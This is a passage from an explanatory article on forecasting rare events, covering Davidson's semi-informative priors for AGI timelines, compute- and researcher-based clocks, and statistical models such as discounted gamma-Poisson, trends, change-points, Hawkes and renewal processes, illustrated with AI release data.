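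The first-trial probability matters much more, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson looked at ambitious technologies that established scientific fields had set out to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes makes such projects look easier than they are. Allowing for this, Davidson settled on a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which moves the forecast for 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, gives the first-trial probability as 4%. That is the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about 15%.)

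### Researchers and computing power

Davidson then tried two alternatives to treating each calendar year as a trial. One counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, and the other counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power ever used to train an AI system.

The choice of percentages comes from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the level of technology A grows at a rate proportional to L × A^φ, where L is the number of researchers. If φ is below 1, A ends up proportional to a power of cumulative research, R^(1/(1−φ)). Each 1% increase in R then raises A by a fixed percentage (2.01% when φ = 0.5). Davidson adds the assumption that each 1% increase in A has the same chance of leading to AGI, which is a judgement about research that the algebra doesn't support. If equal absolute increases in A had equal chances, later 1% increases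 would be more likely to lead to AGI than earlier ones.

To set the first-trial probability, Davidson assumed that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. Davidson's preferred estimate of AI's growth rate was about 11%. At that rate, a year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% steps as a year at 4.3%, so the 64 failed years count as 159 years at 4.3%, and the next 16 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(300 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

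| What the clock counts | Central estimate for 2036 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4% | 1.5–9% |
| 1% increases in total researcher-years | 8% | 2–15% |
| 1% increases in the largest training run | 15% | 2–25% |

A faster clock has a limited effect on the forecast if it ran equally fast in the past, because it adds past failures as well as future opportunities. If the clock runs k times as fast as the calendar throughout, the central forecast is 16k/(300 + 80k), which is always below Laplace's 20%. A forecaster can exceed 20% only by expecting the clock to speed up, or by starting the count later and so ignoring some of the failures.

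Much of the 15% for computing power comes from estimates that start the count late. Davidson first treated five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research, based partly on an OpenAI study in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total research on AI roughly doubled. With the other central settings, this gave a forecast of 7% if the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson raised the overall figure to 15% after averaging in estimates based on the computation done by brains and by evolution, some of which start the count only when training runs become large enough to be relevant.

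Weighting the three clocks equally gave an overall estimate of about 8%. Davidson also allowed for late starts and for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and gave a final range of 1% to 18%.

If we assume people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC and count every year equally, the forecast for 2036 falls to 0.22%. But far fewer people were alive to try in ancient times, and weighting each year by world population reduces the almost 7,000 years before 1956 to 168 trials. Weighting by economic growth gives 220 trials, and weighting by technological progress gives 139. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the choice among these three weightings hardly matters, because each puts the forecast at about 3%.

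### Does it matter that research is not a series of trials?

AI researchers build on earlier results, so success was much less likely in 1957 than decades later. Davidson discusses this objection to fixed yearly odds at length, including in a reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two academic reviewers of his report.

One reply is to start the count later, for example in 1966, though Davidson admits that the true chance would rise gradually rather than jump that year. Another is to model AGI as several achievements that researchers must all complete. The most general reply, in the report's Appendix 12, is that the trials only serve to produce a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. If that distribution is reasonable, it doesn't matter that the trials are fictional.

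This reply is logically sound. Suppose AGI requires a fixed number of years of work, with no luck involved, and the forecaster doesn't know the number. If the forecaster assigns a probability of 299/(299 + n) to the number exceeding n, every forecast of the arrival date will match Davidson's central calendar forecast exactly. The assumption of independent trials cannot be a flaw in that forecast, because a model without them gives the same probabilities.

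The reply holds only if the shape of the distribution matters less than the inputs. We can check this by changing the shape while keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%.

| Belief about the total time AGI takes | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Davidson's distribution | 4.2% |
| Lognormal with the same median, 299 years | 4.5% |
| Two independent achievements, both needed | 5.4% |
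| A hundred independent achievements, all needed | 6.9% |
| Normal, 110 years give or take 15 | 2.2% |

The third and fourth rows are Davidson's own calculations. The forecast varies about threefold across the five shapes, but sixfold across the range of first-trial probabilities Davidson considers reasonable. Appendix 12 is therefore mostly right for a forecast 16 years ahead by someone with little idea how hard AGI is.

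Davidson's framework is less convincing for short forecasts. His distribution gives AGI a 0.27% chance of arriving in 2021, and the normal distribution in the last row gives it about a tenth of that. Davidson concedes that the framework's near-term forecasts are too high, because it ignores how far AI still has to go. The framework also cannot represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after.

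The models with several achievements also give the same forecast as the simple one only because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are left. If the forecaster knew that three independent achievements remained, each with the 20% chance by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives after 64 failures, the chance of completing all three would be only 0.8%.

Appendix 12 also applies only to a single event. For a series of events, such as model releases, forecasters need to know how the first affects the second, and they can't learn that from a distribution over the effort needed for the first. The argument therefore can't justify ignoring contagion or a common cause when forecasting how many breakthroughs will occur.

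### The compute clock since 2020

Training runs have grown faster than the cautious version of Davidson's forecast assumed. In that version, the largest run in 2036 would cost $100 million, and computing would be 100 times cheaper than in 2020. That comes to about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, based on the 3 × 10²³ used for GPT-3. GPT-6 Astra had already exceeded that total by September 2026, with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's estimates.

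A more serious problem is that compute may no longer measure progress well. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports similar remarks by another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

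On Davidson's clock, a model that advances the frontier without being the largest so far adds no trials. A forecaster who used that clock would miss the progress and underestimate the chance of AGI.

A count of raw operations leaves out improvements in algorithms and data, so the obvious fix is to count effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, which includes better data as well as better algorithms. Data can matter more than algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as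 efficient.

Researchers disagree on how fast effective compute grows. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, but estimates that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that the high figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, so later models could easily match them with much less.

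Our World in Data estimates that training compute has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Effective compute then doubles 3.7 times a year if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 8 times if it improves 60-fold. After ten years without success at 3.7 doublings a year, the Laplace rule gives a 9% chance of success in the next year if the pace stays the same and 18% if it rises to 8. A forecaster who used the lower estimate for the past and the higher one for the future would therefore double the forecast, even if much of the difference between the estimates came from how they were measured.

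Multiplying compute by efficiency may not be valid, because efficiency may itself depend on how much compute the developer uses. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, partly support using raw compute in place of calendar time. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that the horizon's growth must be proportional to compute growth. If so, a count of compute doublings would indirectly include algorithmic progress. The historical match is weak evidence, since anything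 that grew steadily over those years would fit as well, including calendar time. Time horizons now double nearly twice as fast as before, so the model implies that compute is also growing nearly twice as fast as before. Outsiders can't easily check this, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

### Which clock should a forecaster use?

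A forecast that counts human researcher-years instead of calendar years misses the growing share of research done by AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Another option is to combine labour and compute in one clock, which Davidson's 2021 report suggested as future work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

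labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour includes work done by AI, and compute means the computing power used for research. The weights are close to the equal weights Cotra assumed, so quadrupling labour alone roughly doubles the pace, while quadrupling both labour and research compute quadruples it. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably increased its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. On that assumption, AI accounts for less than half of the company's acceleration, not the 80% METR estimated. A clock that combines labour and compute is more realistic than one based on either alone, but the forecaster needs figures for both, and companies rarely publish them.

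Past events can help forecasters choose a clock if there are enough of them. Given a total of 15 events, the invented record is 42 times as probable on a clock that advanced 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in the four years as it is on calendar time. But this doesn't show that effort is the right input, because anything else that doubled every year would fit equally well.

When no events have occurred, the evidence about which clock fits better is much weaker. Davidson started with equal weight on the calendar clock and the researcher clock, using central settings for both. After 64 years of failure, the weight on the researcher clock had fallen only from 50% to 44%. It is therefore reasonable to average several clocks, as long as the forecaster updates the weights as evidence comes in.

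While inputs grow steadily, a forecaster can also put off choosing between some clocks. In the example of ten yearly doublings, the clocks that count years and doublings both give a 9% chance of success next year. If the field instead repeats last year's 512 units of effort, the clock that counts years still gives 9%, but the one that counts doublings gives 5.5% and the one that counts units gives 33%.

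## Which models allow for changing rates and clustered events?

When no measurable input tracks the rate of events, a forecaster can model changes in the rate directly. Some models let the rate drift, grow or jump while events stay independent. Others let events cluster or follow a cycle. All of them need more information than the gamma-Poisson forecast, and a record of a dozen events often doesn't contain enough.

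### Discounting old counts

The smallest repair is to make the gamma-Poisson forecast forget. Harvey and Fernandes (1989), in *Time series models for count or qualitative observations*, proposed a model that does this, and Fernandes (1990), in *Non-Gaussian Structural Time Series Models*, sets out the details. Before adding a new year's data, the forecaster multiplies both gamma parameters by a factor ω between 0 and 1. A year with y events then changes them to

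a ← ωa + y and b ← ωb + 1

When ω = 1, this is the ordinary update. A smaller ω leaves the mean rate a/b unchanged but divides the variance by ω, so the forecaster becomes less sure that last year's rate still holds. A count that is j years old has a weight of ω^j, so the total weight cannot exceed 1/(1 − ω) years of data, which is two years if the forecaster halves the weight of old data every year.

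For the invented record of 1, 2, 4 and 8 events in successive years, halving the weight of past data each year raises the forecast for year five from 4 events to 5.7. The calculation starts with the usual virtual event and discounts it along with the rest. The standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 3.4, and the chance of 16 or more events from about 0.009% to 1.2%.

The discounted forecast still lags behind growth. If the doubling continues, it settles at a third of the actual count, while the undiscounted forecast falls further behind every year. The discounted forecast is also flat, at 5.7 for year six and every later year, although its standard deviation grows to 4.8 by year nine. Ahn, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Observation-Driven State-Space Count Models for Panel Data*, prove that the variance in this model eventually grows without limit. They also extend the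 model so that the rate can return towards a long-run average, which suits car insurance claims better than it does a young technology.

Fernandes picks the ω that makes the record most probable. For the invented record that is about 0.4, but this value makes the record only 3.2 times as probable as no discounting does. Four counts are too few to estimate ω. In Fernandes's simulations of small and moderate samples, a significant share of the estimates were exactly 1 even though the true value was lower, so an estimate of 1 is poor evidence of a constant rate. Fernandes also says values of practical interest are usually above 0.8. Halving every year is drastic by that standard, and a forecaster who does it should have a reason from outside the counts.

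### Exponential and power-law trends

Unlike discounting, which allows the rate to rise or fall, a trend model assumes that it moves in one direction. The usual trend model is exponential, λ(t) = λ₀e^(gt). With the rate doubling every year, it fits the invented record perfectly and forecasts 16 events for year five.

Four counts give only a rough estimate of growth, even when the model fits them perfectly. An approximate 95% interval for the yearly growth factor runs from 1.2 to 3.4, and the interval for the expected count in year five runs from 5.5 to 47.

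A power-law trend has the rate

λ(t) = cβt^(β−1)

so the expected total after t years is ct^β. Reliability engineers use it for machines that break down more often as they age (β above 1) or less often as their makers fix faults (β below 1). They call it the Crow-AMSAA model, as JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026) does, and HBK's *Practical methods for analyzing the reliability of repairable systems* credits Crow (1974) with first applying it to data from several systems.

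Fitting the power law to the invented record gives a β of about 2.3. The expected counts for the first four years are 0.6, 2.5, 4.7 and 7.2, and the forecast for the fifth is 10. The record is only 1.3 times as probable under the exponential trend as under the power law, so a forecaster has little basis in the counts for choosing between 10 and the exponential trend's 16. The forecasts differ because percentage growth under a power law slows over time, to 32% a year by the end of year four. A power law also needs a start date. Moving that date back a year, with no events in the added year, raises the forecast from 10 to 12.

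The interval around a fitted trend is valid only if the trend continues. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, that trend reaches about 8 hours by late November 2026, or 14 hours at the fast end of the interval. METR's figure for the best public models by then was up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had since changed its tasks, but its newer doubling-time estimate of 110 days is well outside the original interval.

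### Change-points

When a rate changes abruptly once and stays at its new level, a change-point model fits better than a trend. The rate is λ₁ up to a date τ and λ₂ after it, and the forecaster estimates all three. Akman and Raftery (1986), in *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process*, give a test for such a change and interval estimates for its date. Achcar, Loibel and Andrade, in *Interfailure Data with Constant Hazard Function in the Presence of Change-Points*, credit Akman and Raftery with a Bayesian version, which weights every possible date by how well it fits the data. The standard example is British coal-mining disasters, which averaged 3.1 a year up to 1891 and 0.9 a year afterwards.

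Suppose the forecaster applies the Bayesian version to the invented record, starting with a 50% chance of no change and dividing the rest equally among jumps at the end of years one, two and three. The forecaster also needs a proper prior for each rate, here an exponential distribution with a mean of 4. A flat prior won't work, because the comparison between the one-rate and two-rate models would depend on an arbitrary constant. The record raises the chance of a change from 50% to 82%. The most likely date is the end of year two, at 38%, and the forecast for year five is 5.6 events.

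That forecast is low because the model allows only one jump, which it treats as already past. It fits steady growth as a single step somewhere in the middle of the record. Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, treat the number of jumps as unknown. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes adding, moving or removing a jump and keeps the proposals in proportion to how well they explain the data. But this version still doesn't predict when the next jump will come. A forecaster has to add that separately, for example as a 20% chance each year of a new tool that triples the rate.

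Heaton and colleagues, who date animal bones and traces of human settlement, warn that a jump in the rate may reflect which samples archaeologists chose to date. Similarly, a jump in a list of AI incidents may reflect its editors searching harder.

Failing to find a break can also mislead. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) modeled the link between American AI patents and Google searches, and found no robust breaks around the AI milestones of 2022. This is weak evidence about whether research changed that year, because the patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing. The data end in December 2023, so they omit most applications filed after ChatGPT's release.

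### What each method loses if growth stops

The table compares the methods' errors if the invented record's rate keeps doubling with their errors if growth ends in year four and the rate stays at 8 a year. The last column gives each method's forecast for year six if exactly 8 events occur in year five.

| Method | Forecast for year five | Error if growth stops | Error if doubling continues | Forecast for year six |
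|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4 | −4 | −12 | 4.8 |
| One possible change-point | 5.6 | −2.4 | −10.4 | 6.6 |
| Halving old data | 5.7 | −2.3 | −10.3 | 6.9 |
| Last year only | 9 | +1 | −7 | 9 |
| Power-law trend | 10 | +2 | −6 | 11 |
| Exponential trend | 16 | +8 | 0 | 15.5 |

The exponential trend would produce the largest forecast errors after a stop, and it adjusts slowly. It still forecasts 15.5 events after one flat year and 14.3 after two, because it fits one growth rate to the whole record and treats the missing events as chance variation.

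Forecasting from only the last year does well in this comparison, but it relies on a single count. If the rate is 8 and chance produces 4 events in the last year, the forecast is 5. If chance produces 12, the forecast is 13. The constant-rate forecast is wrong in both columns, though by less than the exponential trend's error of 8 if growth stops.

### When is a constant rate good enough?

A forecaster can compare the error from drift with the error that comes from having few events. Suppose that the rate changes by a fraction g a year. The average rate over a record of T years is roughly the rate at its midpoint, T/2 years ago. The average over the next t years is roughly the rate t/2 years from now. These two moments are (T + t)/2 years apart, so the constant-rate estimate is off by a fraction of about g(T + t)/2. Chance contributes its own error, because the relative standard deviation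 of a rate estimated from S events is about 1/√S. Drift therefore matters once

g(T + t)/2 > 1/√S

With 4 events in 2 years, a forecast for the next 6 months and a rate that grows by 30% a year, the left side is 0.3 × 2.5/2 = 0.38 and the right side is 1/√4 = 0.5, so a constant rate is adequate. For the invented record of 15 events in four years, the left side is 0.69 × 5/2 = 1.73 and the right side is 0.26, so a constant rate is inadequate. Even growth of about 10% a year would matter for that record.

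"Adequate" means only that chance is the larger source of error. In the first example, the time-invariant Laplace rule gives a 67% chance of at least one event in the six months, and correcting for growth raises it to 78%. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty from estimating the rate from only four events, which puts the chance anywhere from 33% to 92%. A forecaster with good outside evidence of 30% growth should still make the correction, since it has no downside. The rule is for the more common case in which the drift is a guess, and estimating it from the same four events would add more error than it removed.

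The rule also shows how much history to use. If events arrive at λ a year and the forecast period is short, the two errors are equal for a record of about

T = (4/(g²λ))^(1/3) years

For a rate of 8 events a year that doubles annually, this comes to one year, which is why using only the last year's data worked well in the example above. For a rate of 3 events a year that grows by 1% annually, roughly the figures for basic innovations in the twentieth century, it comes to 24 years.

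### Rates that vary at random

Models with trends or change-points still treat events as independent, so they can't widen a forecast enough when events share causes. The negative binomial model, which economists have fitted to innovations, widens the forecast by multiplying each year's rate by a random factor with variance α. The forecaster needs enough yearly counts to estimate α and has to account for any trend first. If the model is fitted to the invented record with a constant mean, it treats growth as noise. The chance of 16 or more events then rises from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 210, but the expected count stays near 4.

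A Cox process is more general. It is a Poisson process whose rate is itself random and can rise and fall over time, and *Hawkes Processes* (2015) traces the idea to the statistician David Cox. If Λ is the rate added up over the forecast period, the number of events N has

variance of N = mean of Λ + variance of Λ

Suppose a field produces an average of 2 results in ordinary years and 10 in years when a new tool is available, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. The mean is 6 and the variance is 6 + 16 = 22. The chance of a year without results is 6.8%, compared with 0.25% under a Poisson forecast with the same mean.

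This model's forecast also adjusts quickly to new results within the year. Three results in the first quarter raise the chance that the tool has arrived from 50% to 94%, and raise the forecast for the other nine months from 4.5 results to 7.2. To use the model, the forecaster has to specify how the rate changes, especially how long busy periods last. A dozen events are rarely enough to estimate this, so in practice forecasters rely on what they know about the common cause, such as how often laboratories release models that are much better at mathematics.

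### Hawkes processes

In a Cox process the events have no effect on the rate. A Hawkes process is a model of contagion, in which every event raises the rate for a while:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier events, and φ describes how the influence of an event at time tᵢ fades. According to *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024), Alan Hawkes introduced the model in 1971, and much of its recent popularity may come from finance. In a version with several series of events, events in one series can raise the rate in another. A forecaster might use this version to represent laboratories that respond to one another's releases.

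The total area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. Each background event starts a cluster with an average of 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) events, so the overall rate is μ/(1 − n). If n is above 1, a cluster can keep growing forever.

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, use the fact that over long periods the variance of the count divided by its mean is 1/(1 − n)². Clusters arrive as a Poisson process, so this ratio equals the mean of the squared cluster size divided by the mean cluster size. Cluster sizes have a mean of 1/(1 − n) and a variance of n/(1 − n)³, which gives 1/(1 − n)². With n = 0.5, clusters average two events and the variance of the count is four times its mean. With n = 0.8, the variance is 25 times the mean.

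Turning the formula round gives a quick estimate of n from nothing but counts:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

Abraham and colleagues list Hawkes processes among the models that researchers should test on AI incidents. Their monthly counts for self-driving cars have a variance 1.2 times their mean, which gives an n of about 0.09. That would mean almost no contagion, but under-reporting hides clusters. If only a random 8% of collisions reached the database, the full counts would have a variance 3.6 times their mean, and n would be 0.47.

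When the rate changes, the estimate of n can be too high instead. The invented record gives n = 0.37, although a smooth doubling with no contagion explains it completely. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) simulated price changes in a futures market as a Poisson process whose rate was constant within each day and matched that day's real activity. No event triggered any other, so the true n was zero. When they fitted a Hawkes model to successive two-month stretches, the estimate of n was close to 1 for most of the 14 years covered, and the usual goodness-of-fit test did not reject the model.

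A forecaster can let the background rate μ vary, but if μ is flexible enough to follow every burst, the estimate of n falls to zero. Specialists disagree about n even when they have very large data sets. Hardiman and Bouchaud found that their estimate of n for S&P 500 futures rose towards 1 as they counted price changes over longer windows, and they saw this as support for the view that nearly every price change results from earlier ones. Filimonov and Sornette had already rejected that conclusion when Hardiman, Bouchaud and a colleague reached it in an earlier paper, arguing that shifts in trading activity could produce an estimate near 1. Records of AI events are thousands of times shorter and their rates change more, so an n estimated from dates alone means little.

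In the one test of Hawkes models on AI data, Rafe and Das fitted them to patent publications in eight areas of AI and forecast the monthly counts for 2023. Their preferred model had a typical error of 471 patents, compared with 532 for a simple Hawkes process. Because there were only 12 months to score, the 95% interval for the first figure is wide (362 to 556), and the improvement could be due to chance. They did not compare either model with a Poisson model with a trend, so the study can't show whether the contagion term helped.

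The standard Hawkes model also assumes that an event can only raise the rate of later events, so every triggered event adds to the total. If laboratories respond to competitors' releases only by launching earlier than planned, the model will predict too many releases.

### Renewal models for regular releases

A renewal model suits the opposite problem, events that are too evenly spaced. It treats the gaps between events as independent draws from one distribution. If f(x) is the density of gaps of length x and F(x) is the share of gaps shorter than x, the hazard x days after the last event is

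h(x) = f(x)/(1 − F(x))

A gamma distribution with shape k is a convenient choice for the gaps between events, and its standard deviation is the mean divided by √k. When k = 1, the gaps are exponential and the process is Poisson. Larger values of k make the events more regular.

The five known gaps between Anthropic's Opus models have a mean of 78 days and a standard deviation of 19, which gives an estimated k of about 16. With that k, the chance of another Opus model in the next 30 days is below 0.1% just after a release and 79% if 70 days have passed without one. A Poisson process with the same average gap gives 32% in both cases.

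Five gaps are too few to estimate k with any precision. If k were 4, as for a development cycle with four equal stages, the 79% would fall to 52%. The model also assumes that the cycle stays the same. Including the two Opus gaps known only as an average would shorten the mean gap from 78 days to 70.

The gaps also need to come from a single cycle. *Real Option AI* (2025) presents a theory in which a laboratory chooses between cheap, reversible patches and costly releases that are harder to undo. This choice produces frequent small updates and long quiet spells before each large release. A forecaster who pooled the small updates with the large releases would find irregular gaps and miss the cycle in the large ones.

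A renewal model is less useful for releases across the industry. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to their analysis before the next model comes out, so it measures how long they would have to wait. From a random day between August 7, 2025 and May 27, 2026, the mean wait for a new model from any of the companies studied was 14.5 days and the median was 10.3. The median was 71% of the mean, compared with 69% in a Poisson process and 100% with perfectly regular releases. This gives no sign of a common release cycle, though it is only one ratio from one period, and the longest gap fell over the winter holidays.

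### Averaging over models

Short records are rarely enough to identify a single best model, so a forecaster can use several and take a weighted average of their probabilities. Each model's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the record under that model, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The ratio of the record's probabilities under two models is called a Bayes factor. Guttorp and Thorarinsdottir (2010) review this approach for Poisson, Cox and cluster processes.

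Suppose the forecaster starts by giving a 50% chance to a constant rate, 25% to a rate that doubles every year, and 25% to a rate that doubles until year four and then stays level. Given a total of 15 events, the invented record is 42 times as probable under either doubling model as under the constant rate. The probability of the constant rate therefore falls to 2.3%, and that of each doubling model rises to 48.8%. The combined forecast for year five is about 12 events with a standard deviation of 5.4, compared with 3.4 for a Poisson forecast with the same mean.

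The factor of 42 overstates the support for the doubling models, because the forecaster could have chosen them after seeing the counts. Spreading the same weight evenly over growth factors of 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 would give an average factor of 21, which still leaves the constant rate with less than 5% of the weight.

The two doubling models agree about every year so far, so the record can't change how likely one is relative to the other, and more flexible statistics would not help. Whether to forecast 8 or 16 depends entirely on what the forecaster knows from other sources, such as whether funding will keep growing or whether the rise came from a one-time switch to smaller releases.

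Once year five is over, though, the average adapts much faster than a fitted trend. If year five had 8 events, the weight on the model in which growth has stopped jumps to 91%, and the forecast for year six is about 10. The exponential trend refitted to the same five counts still forecasts 15.5.

Davidson's published forecast of AGI, for example, makes this kind of adjustment by averaging clocks based on years, researchers and computing power. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Beck gives users of the forecasting site Metaculus the more general advice to compare the rates from several sets of past cases and perhaps combine them. Beck says the main reason to depart from a historical rate is a dramatic change in the underlying conditions.

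Beck's example is American inflation, which exceeded 5% in 15 of the 73 years before the pandemic surge but in none of the last 30 of those years. The historical rate was therefore between 0% and about 20%, depending on the window, and Beck admits staying too close to such rates and missing the surge. Discounting old data would have made that forecast worse, because the recent decades were calm. An average of models would have done better only if one of them had allowed a pandemic to change the rate.
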